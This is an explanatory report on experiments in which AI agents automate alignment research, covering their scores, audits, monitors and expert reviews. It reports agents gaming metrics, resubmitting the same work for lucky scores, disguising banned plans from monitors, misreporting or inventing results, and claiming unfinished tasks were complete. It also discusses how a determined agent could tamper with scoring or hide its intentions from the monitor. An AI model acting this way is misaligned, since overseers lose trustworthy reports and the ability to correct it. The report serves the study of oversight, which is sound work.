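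| The method suits only these models | High | Trials on other models |

Two of these require a person or another AI system to read what the agent did and decide whether it respects the purpose of the research. The experiment is close to a counterexample to the first claim, that errors survive more often where checks are weak. The maths shortcut passed every automatic test, although it looks like an obvious shortcut when described in one sentence.

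But a reader has to find that sentence among hundreds of pages. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar experiments at an organisation with its own alignment team. Four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours at a time, submitted a couple of hundred findings, and competed on a leaderboard based on a held-out score. In one run, they had to teach a model made-up combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work.

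Arcadia Impact then examined the run more closely with a technique it calls a check-in. A check-in copies an agent's conversation partway through the run, asks the copy what it is trying to achieve, and has another model rate how well the answer and the agent's behaviour match the researcher's intentions. The check-ins revealed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. A second had stopped using the practice score and was tuning directly against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to try for a lucky result. A human expert had missed all three problems, although they didn't spoil the run as a whole.

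Arcadia Impact suspects that researchers who think they know how a run went will ask their AI tools to look for what they already expect. Check-ins also have weaknesses. An agent can lie in its answer, and asking how it would behave without the competition may itself prompt an admission.

Agents can converge on a way of cheating as readily as on a research idea. In another of Arcadia Impact's runs, an AI judge graded a blog post the agents were writing, and they discovered that it could give the same text quite different marks. All of them ended up resubmitting unchanged text in the hope of a better mark, and they went back to doing so after the researchers asked them to try new things. Agents did the same in a rerun with a different Claude model and fewer time constraints. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agents had to argue for a conclusion the researchers had chosen in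 advance.

Telling an agent what the score is for doesn't reliably prevent this. In a comment on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a reader described asking Claude to write a program that redraws images as polygons. He told Claude that the visible score was only a proxy and that the real goal was to do well on a hidden test set, but Claude's last 13 submissions were the same program with different random seeds. Changing the seed made little sense as a way to do well on the hidden test set, so it looks more like a habit than a calculated attempt to cheat. This is one anecdote, but it resembles what Wen and colleagues saw.

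### Whether PGR measures the hard part

Leike, who co-authored the weak-to-strong experiment, had already named weak-to-strong generalisation in *Alignment is not solved* as an area where PGR makes progress measurable. Critics reply that a number can be easy to compute and still measure little progress on the hard problem of supervising a system whose work people can't judge.

One version of this objection dates from the original OpenAI paper. In the LessWrong discussion *openai superalignment weak to strong generalization*, a commenter pointed out that the strong model already did well on some tasks after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. The weak teacher might therefore be drawing out existing knowledge rather than teaching anything. EM Posterior does this explicitly, since it begins by asking the strong model for its opinion. People supervising a superhuman model would also want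 to draw out its knowledge, so this isn't a fault in itself. But a small Qwen model has no reason to hide its opinion of two chat replies, while a more capable system might have a reason to hide its opinion of whether its own plan is safe.

The teacher's mistakes may also differ from those of human supervisors. A half-billion-weight model makes mistakes largely because it is small, and a larger model often avoids them. People's mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks are systematic, and the stronger model may make the same ones. The experiment can't easily test for this because the "correct" labels in the main chat datasets are themselves human preferences. If the raters had a common bias, a student that reproduced it perfectly would get a PGR of 1.

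PGR is also an average, so it doesn't show where the remaining errors are. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) proposes a separate measure for cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is unsure. Suppose a strong model closes 97 per cent of the gap and all its remaining errors are in such cases. Those errors would have little effect on the score, but a human supervisor would be least able to catch them.

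Later work on similar problems has also found that a high score on familiar data doesn't always carry over to new data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied reward models, which learn to predict human preferences for use in training. When the test used the same kind of data as the training, the student trained with the best weak-to-strong method outperformed a model trained on correct labels by 0.11 points on average. On new kinds of preference data, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels for those data, and students trained with the other methods fell 6.27 to 8.05 points short. The weak teacher didn't cause all of this shortfall, because even correct labels from one dataset transfer imperfectly to another.

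Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and they don't claim to have automated alignment research in general. Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck moves from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, by which they mean finding models, data and scores that agents can improve against without overfitting (fitting the quirks of one test). They also think that if experiments are cheap enough, variety may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying.

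Africa (2026) had reached a similar view a month earlier in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*. He argued that the hard part was turning vague worries about AI into precise questions, and that running experiments was no longer the main constraint. He thought AI could suggest such questions, but that a person still had to judge whether a question captured the original worry, and he didn't expect that to change within 18 months. In one run since then, Arcadia Impact's agents devised harder tests of their own, though people still had to decide whether the results were any good.

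Anthropic hopes that progress on this problem will help with problems that have no score. If a weak-to-strong method worked across many subjects, developers could use it with imperfect human ratings to train a model to judge fuzzier qualities, such as whether a research project is well planned. This would work only if the method corrected the mistakes in those ratings. If the model made the same mistakes as the people rating the work, it would repeat them with more confidence, and nobody could detect this by computing a PGR, because that requires correct answers.

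In the meantime, Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents use several domains and datasets during the search and keeping new ones for the final test. Chen and colleagues later studied ten alignment failures instead of one problem, and tested the agents' methods on models up to 4.7 times larger.

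## Alignment research with many scores: fixing ten known failures

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had one score to raise, and several of their tricks raised it without solving the problem. In a later experiment, released in August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave each team of agents three to five benchmarks at once. The agents had to find training methods that made a small model less prone to a known failure, such as lying under pressure or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. They took on ten failures, one at a time, and a method didn't count if it made the model measurably worse at other tasks.

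### From literature survey to leaderboard

Each run began with four Claude agents that read the literature and wrote up earlier methods in a shared survey, as recipes another agent could follow. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on the same failure, each repeating the same loop:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and picks a method.

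2. It writes a short paper that describes the method, the reasons for it and the training data, but gives no results. The system freezes this text, so the agent can't rewrite its explanation to fit the outcome.

3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or that trains on the output of Claude or any larger model. A second monitor checks that the code matches the paper.

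4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The result goes onto a leaderboard and, with a copy of the code, onto a shared forum.

The agent then starts a fresh session with a memory file of what it has tried. The loop ran until scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. The ten runs produced 1,601 methods. The target models were open and had two to seven billion weights.

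One example is the agent's best method for reducing deception. Google's Gemma-2-2B can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may say Sydney if a passage in the prompt does, or if a user offers a tip for that answer. Training it to ignore such additions may also make it ignore legitimate instructions about format. The agent therefore built pairs of examples that contained the same passage, once with a true statement and once with a false one. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so contradicting everything wouldn't help. It was trained only on answers it had generated itself.

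### Why several benchmarks are harder to game than one

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. This is the PGR calculation with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and a perfect score as the ceiling. For example, a model that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has closed 0.8 of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. For two benchmarks, that is the square root of the product of the two fractions, and it counts as zero if either fraction is zero or negative.

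| Method | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a quirk of A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Exploits A and helps slightly on B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.20 |
| Helps on both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On an ordinary average, the second method would come first. On the geometric mean, it scores half as much as the third.

To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues let one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that a model has to process. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two benchmarks used for scoring in the main experiment, it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, so the geometric mean would have been zero.

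A chart in Chen and colleagues' paper shows that the method also closed 69.4 per cent of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out test for prompt injection in the main experiment. The method would therefore have passed the held-out test easily, despite failing on two of the three scored benchmarks. A single hidden test gives limited protection, at least when it resembles the benchmark the agents tuned on.

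A geometric mean doesn't help if the same trick works on every benchmark. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful, the obvious trick is to refuse everything, and adding more jailbreak benchmarks wouldn't expose it. When Chen and colleagues ran three more teams on one jailbreak benchmark each, they also measured how often the trained models answered harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for methods that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

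### Hidden tests, larger models and open-ended audits

The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The share of the gap closed by their best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

Some held-out benchmarks were harder tests than others. For power seeking, the researchers used new text-adventure games from the same collection the agents were already working on, while for hallucination they used a different dataset. They also chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the originals, so "deception" here covers models that lie under pressure but not models that lie because someone told them to.

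Next, the researchers picked the leading method with the best held-out score for each failure and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains persisted, although the largest of these models had only 14 billion weights.

They also ran automated audits with Petri, an open-source tool, in conversations of up to five turns. A judge model rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The audits were the cleanest test of the main runs, because nobody had used audit scores to choose the methods. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

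How much better varied a good deal:

| | Gap closed on benchmarks | Audit score, untrained | Audit score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 |

On prompt injection, the audit score moved about 86 per cent of the way to the safest rating, which fits the benchmark results. On deception, it moved only about 28 per cent. A judge's ratings aren't an exact scale, but anyone who saw only the benchmark results would think the two problems were about equally close to solved.

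For these two failures, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. A deception method from the middle scored 5.4, no worse than the winner, so moving from the middle to the top apparently brought no improvement that the audit could detect. The benchmarks may have stopped providing useful information, or such small models may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do. Chen and colleagues also point out that the methods might still be improving, but too slowly for an audit of four per failure to show it.

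### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

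The conditions strongly favoured the agents. The researchers wrote a proposal and could not improve it after seeing a score, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy results also somewhat inflates the agents' score. The geometric mean especially disadvantages a single attempt, because an idea that works on two benchmarks and does nothing on the third scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check on other abilities.

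In its summary, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for humans. But the first figure averages the agents' best results over several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The low cost of the search is a more solid finding. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

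### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Opus 4.8

In the main runs, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained, whereas the handover plan requires current models to align stronger successors. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which rates slightly higher (158 against 156) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. The early version had received some initial training with alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

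The agent could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72 per cent.

This doesn't mean that 60 hours of automated work can replace most of a company's alignment training. The agent tuned its data against a Petri audit, and the 65 per cent comes from that same audit, so this trial lacked the independent test that Petri provided in the main runs. The audit also covered only ten failures, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has to deal with others in production, such as political bias. For the same reason, when Anthropic says the agent's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, it is comparing a narrow job with a broad one.

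The researchers blocked some shortcuts by rejecting any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. The rule about refusals proved important in two week-long runs on larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. On the 32-billion-weight model, the highest-scoring submission closed about 48 per cent of the gap, compared with about 22 per cent for the eventual winner, and did better on nine of the ten kinds of failure. The evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 broke this rule. Without it, the agents would have ended the week with a model that looked twice as safe, largely because it refused more harmless requests.

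### How much the capability gate lets through

In the main runs, a method also had to pass a capability gate, a check that training hadn't damaged the model's general abilities. The evaluator tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, with 200 or 300 questions on each. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's.

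Suppose a model follows 75 per cent of 200 instructions before training. With so few instructions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 69 and 81 per cent. If the model follows 63 per cent after training, the range is about 56 to 70 per cent. The two ranges overlap, so the method passes the gate, although the model now fails 24 more of the 200 instructions. The researchers estimate that the gate could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.

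The winning methods used much of this room. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. For reward hacking, the school mathematics score fell by 10 points. Each drop on its own could be noise, which is why the gate let it through. But chance would very rarely produce ten drops out of ten, even after accounting for the runs that shared an untrained model. The gate tested one method at a time, so it couldn't detect a drop shared by all the winners.

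The agents needn't have intended this. If a little damage to other abilities makes a higher safety score possible, a search for the highest score will tend to find methods that do as much damage as the rules allow. The winners of the two week-long runs were similarly close to the limit on refusals. A larger set of questions would narrow the ranges, but the researchers kept the tests short because the evaluator had to run them for every method.

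### Near-unanimous methods and the shared forum

The agents largely chose the same methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the published literature. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse answer and trains it to favour the better one. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents abandoned their shared approach about halfway through and switched to preference optimisation, once it scored better.

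Starting each agent from a different human idea made a team's methods more diverse at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks with seven teams whose five agents each had a different idea, seven whose agents shared one idea, and seven with no human ideas. The teams with no human ideas finished highest. Wen and colleagues had found that different starting directions helped, but they ran only one team per condition.

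The agents made the least progress on sycophancy, where their agreement was nearly complete. They may have settled too early, or the problem may be harder. When an extra run limited the agents to methods that a Claude judge rated as surprising, their best score rose from 23 to 34 per cent. But in the audits, the surprising method did worse than the best ordinary method and barely better than no training. On power seeking, the surprising and ordinary methods tied at 41 per cent, but the audits rated the surprising one far safer. With only one such run per failure, it's hard to say whether the agents' usual agreement hurts their results, but the tie shows that methods with equal benchmark scores can produce very different behaviour.

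To test whether sharing helped, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run without the forum and leaderboard, so that the five agents couldn't see one another's results. After 150 methods, the best score was 17.1 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent with the forum. This is one of the few direct comparisons of agents working apart and together on alignment research, and it suggests that sharing helped.

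It is weak evidence, though, because each condition had only one run. When the agents kept the forum and an existing literature review but lost internet access, the score rose to 29.4 per cent. Internet access probably doesn't make agents worse at research, yet this difference is as large as the one for the forum. The researchers say that repeated runs of the same condition differ by more than this.

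The experiment also measured scores but didn't measure the agents' beliefs. Each forum post came with code and a score, but nothing similar supported the explanation in the frozen paper. A method can succeed for reasons other than the ones its author gives, and the next agent may build on the wrong reason. Methods grew more complex during every run, which may be a sign of this. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score shrank towards zero or reversed. The agents may have shared a habit of adding parts that did little good, and the scores gave them no clear reason to stop.

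### Claude models that check other Claude models

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' logs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, as Arcadia Impact's agents also did. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Some cases fell into more than one category. None of the 39 became a reported winner, and only one, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

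These are the cases that Claude models found in the work of other Claude models. Sonnet 5 read the logs in pieces, and Opus 4.8 reviewed what Sonnet 5 flagged. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that this caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But that doesn't help catch a trick that neither the agent nor the monitor regards as cheating, since the agent would have no reason to mention it.

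Claude models also performed several of the other checks, and each could have its own shared blind spot:

| Check | Checker | What it might miss | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code before training | Opus 4.8 | Training data that imitates a benchmark but seems generic to both models | A held-out benchmark from another source |
| Searching the logs for cheating | Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | A trick that Claude models consider legitimate | New test questions, or a person reading the method |
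| Inventing and judging audit scenarios | Sonnet 4.6 | Bad behaviour that Claude models don't think to test for or don't object to | Another company's model, or human auditors |

Some of the protection didn't depend on any model's opinion. The held-out data sat in a separate user account that the agents' programs had no permission to read. The mathematics test compared the last number in each answer with the correct one. Some of the safety benchmarks also used fixed rules, although others needed a language model to grade free-form answers. In the earlier five-agent example, fixed rules would keep similar thinking by the author and the reviewer from raising the miss rate.

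Fixed rules and hidden data can expose a method that doesn't work, a method that works only on familiar questions, or an agent that has used stolen answers, but not a benchmark that tests the wrong thing. The researchers inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark by hand before using it. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels about 28 per cent of the time.

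There is little sign that the Claude judge scored Claude's methods too generously. It gave the winning deception method only 5.7 out of 10. The ban on training with Claude's output also helped, because it kept the small models from simply copying a style that a Claude judge might prefer. But the agents still designed the training data around their own idea of an honest answer, and the judge may have shared that idea. The risk of bias was greater in the Opus 4.8 trial, where the model under test was also a Claude model. Developers could measure any such bias by having another company's model and a few people judge the same conversations.

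### Failures that this approach can't reach yet

Chen and colleagues expect trouble from agents that try harder to game the score. Their own agents made little effort to hide what they were doing. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or report only its luckiest runs, and might keep its intentions out of the reasoning that the monitor reads. One suggestion is to have agents improve the defences too, by raising the defences' scores on benchmarks for catching sabotage.

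The approach also depends on quick results. In 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one test of a failure that takes two days of work to appear. Progress on such failures could fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The researchers propose training a model to predict which experiments are worth running. That would save time, but a model's prediction would replace a measurement for every experiment a developer skipped.

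Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or because weaker models showed them too rarely for anyone to build a test. The agents then have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into an automatic test, but someone would first have to notice the behaviour in the transcripts and recognise it as a failure.

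## Research without a score: two unpublished questions given to agents

Chen and colleagues' agents could work only on failures that someone had already turned into a benchmark. Much research starts earlier, with a question and no agreed way to score the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had to write a paper answering each question. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed it as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

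### The two questions

David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute helped to set the question about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that a language model shows. It asks whether researchers can break a persona down into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights. Suppose they train a copy of a model to be more formal and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible weights. They can find a cheerful direction in the same way and combine the two:

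new weights = original weights + a × formal direction + b × cheerful direction

where a and b set the strength of each trait. The agent had to produce a method of this kind, find out whether the traits were independent, and test whether they affected some behaviour it hadn't trained for. This matters for alignment because a model's persona influences, for example, how readily it cheats on a task.

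The other question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three colleagues, concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as patient records. TabPFN reads a set of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, its predictions may get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm for this, with full access to the model's internals but no labels for the new data. The alarm also had to stay silent when the data changed in ways that didn't hurt accuracy, such as a change of units. The task resembles the problem of noticing that a deployed AI system has stopped being reliable, though it isn't alignment research.

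### How the agents spent six days

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had internet access, GPU credits and $3,000 for model usage, and could start subagents. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents were much worse at deciding how to use their time. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with over 100 hours left. It then changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internals could do better than one that ignored them. It took the paper through ten rounds of review and revision, and finished with 59 per cent of its model budget unspent.

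Such early rejections are risky when the experiments are quick and small. Suppose that one of six ideas works, but a quick test would show this only 40 per cent of the time. The other 60 per cent of the time, the agent will discard the good idea along with the bad ones and see a pattern in the six failures.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject". The agent had no principled reason for choosing the five traits it studied (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results didn't extend to a set of ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count may go up even if little else in the model changes. Africa also couldn't see what the method was for, since the agent's own results showed that it worked no better than activation steering,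 which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs.

One result that did interest Africa concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without the misbehaviour. But he suspected that no misbehaviour appeared largely because the agent's datasets were small, in which case the finding may only reflect weak training.

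Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". His main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions, but Nguyen recognised it as one of two existing methods, or part of one. The agent's alarm beat two leading alarms on artificial changes to the data. On real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing), and the agent hadn't tested the two leading alarms on those changes.

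The conclusion about internal signals now looks false as well as unproven. In November, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) described an alarm that uses the model's internals. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay right on a few labelled examples of familiar data while contradicting its own earlier predictions on a new batch. If the new batch is familiar too, these goals conflict, and the error on the labelled examples stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can reverse its predictions there without disturbing its other predictions, so the error falls. The alarm goes off when the error is lower than in nearly all of a series of trial runs on familiar data.

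Across 14 datasets, this alarm matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful changes. The theory is less complete, because the main theorem covers only extreme changes and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. They also have an obvious interest in showing that their own method works, but one working alarm is enough to refute the claim that no alarm can work.

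In his review, Nguyen confirmed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the agent's individual experiments were probably right. The agent had also supplied a script to reproduce every result, but anyone who ran it would have confirmed the numbers without learning that the conclusion was wrong.

The agent's paper also contained an impossibility claim that is certainly true. An alarm that sees only unlabelled data cannot detect a change in just the relation between the data and the correct labels, because the unlabelled data look exactly as before. This claim follows from a short logical argument, whereas the claim about internal signals was based on a handful of trials.

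### Whether other readers would have noticed

Part of the experiment shows what a reader could see without knowing what the authors knew. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the paper and a conference review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in either run. Its last review of the TabPFN paper objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's main point. Its last review of the Personas paper criticised the hand-picked traits and asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity.

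A careful reader could therefore have spotted the worst faults from the text alone. But recognising the TabPFN alarm as an existing method took knowledge of the field, and only someone who knew of a working alarm could tell that the paper's conclusion was false rather than just poorly supported. In his review, Africa also complained that the agent had missed the point of his own paper, a complaint few outsiders would share.

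Less careful readers might have accepted the papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the external AI tools the agents consulted, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Human reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues didn't send the agents' papers to reviewers who didn't know that agents had written them, so nobody knows whether such reviewers would have accepted them.

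It's also unclear how accurate the AI reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. To measure the AI reviewer's accuracy, the team would have to give it good papers as well.

Spotting the faults didn't lead the agents to fix them. The AI reviews listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents tended to give all of them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment or starting again. Other agents that build on such a paper may repeat its conclusion without the caveats, as happened with the supposed scorer on the ExploitGym message board.

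### Errors that code could expose

A recalculation or a comparison with the data was enough to find some of the faults in the two projects, but finding others required somebody to question the experiment itself.

| Fault | What code or statistics could do | What needed judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents misreported results | Compare the report with the data | Very little |
| A statistical error seemed to reverse the TabPFN result | Repeat the calculation | Very little |
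| The agent wrote its own version of a rival alarm | Run the rival's public code | Very little |
| Results for five traits didn't extend to ten | Repeat the test with other traits | Deciding which traits matter |
| Word counts may not measure a trait | Compare them with independent ratings | Suspecting the measure |
| Six failures became "no signal works" | Test more signals, without ever exhausting them | Seeing that the conclusion doesn't follow |
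| The Personas method had no clear use | Nothing | Knowing what the field needs |

The agents dealt well with the simplest errors. The team found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five. The TabPFN agent also found the statistical error by itself, but it did not run the rival's public code, which would have been easy.

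Most of the faults that reached the final papers took some judgement to detect. For instance, code could have tested the word counts, but only after someone had decided that they might be misleading. This fits the idea that errors survive where checks are weak, although a reviewer had already pointed out several of these faults.

Unlike the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, these agents didn't appear to cheat. The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to support a better story. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some of the team's collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was a bit like reward hacking. The task may have encouraged this, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they hadn't found an answer.

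### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether the agent software or the choice of model explained the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and got a similar result. The experiments were too small, the agent's paper made no new contribution, and the AI reviewers again rejected it. The paper by Kirgis and colleagues includes no review by Nguyen of this run, so the verdict is the team's own.

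The new agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It did better in one respect, because it found and used a real dataset in which the population had changed, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

Models from two companies both reported a negative result on a question that seems to have a positive answer. Correlated errors would look like this, but the question may also have been too hard for either model. The team doesn't say that GPT-5.6 Sol claimed nobody could succeed, which would be a much bigger mistake than reporting that its own attempts failed.

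### Human steering and oversold results

Nobody gave these agents scientific advice while they worked, which is not how researchers at AI companies usually use agents. At OpenAI, people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI says more complex tasks need more steering. The figure doesn't distinguish between a researcher who corrected a mistaken conclusion and one who supplied a missing detail. It also covers only tasks with a clear outcome, so it probably leaves out many open-ended research questions.

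In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt, one of the ExploitGym investigators, reports a more troubling problem. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, difficult tasks, they often left parts undone, played down problems and claimed to have finished, much as other models do on coding tasks. In one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to miss that B is A. Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't.

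Greenblatt saw such behaviour mostly on harder and larger tasks, and on those that a program couldn't easily check. This is one researcher's observation, and he didn't count cases or compare the same task with and without an automatic check. Tasks that are hard to check also tend to be hard to do, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern. He acknowledges that he uses the models in unusual ways that make the problem more common. An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on LessWrong, and objected to the post's mood but not to its particular claims.

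Greenblatt also noticed that models often declare a difficult result impossible when the obstacles aren't clear, as the TabPFN agent did. But in his experience, they almost never express doubt about the quality of their own work. Nguyen, by contrast, praised the TabPFN paper for its honesty and said it sometimes overstated its limitations. The newer model or the repeated reviews may explain the difference.

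Redwood Research also reports that AI reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups, even when Greenblatt had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer while achieving less. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the problem would greatly diminish within a year on tasks like his. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

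### How much two cases can show

Before the experiment, twelve of the team's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 per cent. If that were the true rate, both papers would still be rejected 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the two rejections are only weak evidence against that estimate. The logs are more informative because they show how the agents went wrong, although the team decided which failures to look for.

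The reviewers weren't neutral, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Stephan Rabanser, who co-wrote the TabPFN work, also belonged to the core team that ran the experiment. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The team disclosed this and published the reviews so others could judge for themselves.

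Larger evaluations exist, but few combine open questions with expert judgement. MLR-Bench, for example, has 201 research topics, but a language model grades the results. In another evaluation, none of 117 papers written by agents met the standard of a leading conference. A count of rejections doesn't show which errors a reviewer would have missed, though. To find those errors, researchers need questions whose answers someone already knows. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers of this kind with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

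## Conceptual alignment research, where argument is the only check

Nguyen could tell that the TabPFN agent had reached a false conclusion because he knew the field and later built an alarm that worked. For some questions in alignment, reviewers have no comparable way to check an answer. Conceptual alignment research is work that people can judge only by argument, not by experiment or formal proof. It includes working out how an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goals, criticising plans for systems that don't exist yet, and deciding what one model's test results imply about the next.

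Well-informed people can argue for years without agreeing. In 2021 the prominent alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated how abruptly AI would advance. Josh Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (February 2025), recalls that people were confused about which of them was right. He describes a common worry that research by AI agents will be like that debate, full of reasonable points that nobody can confirm.

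### Will a more capable model be as honest as the last one?

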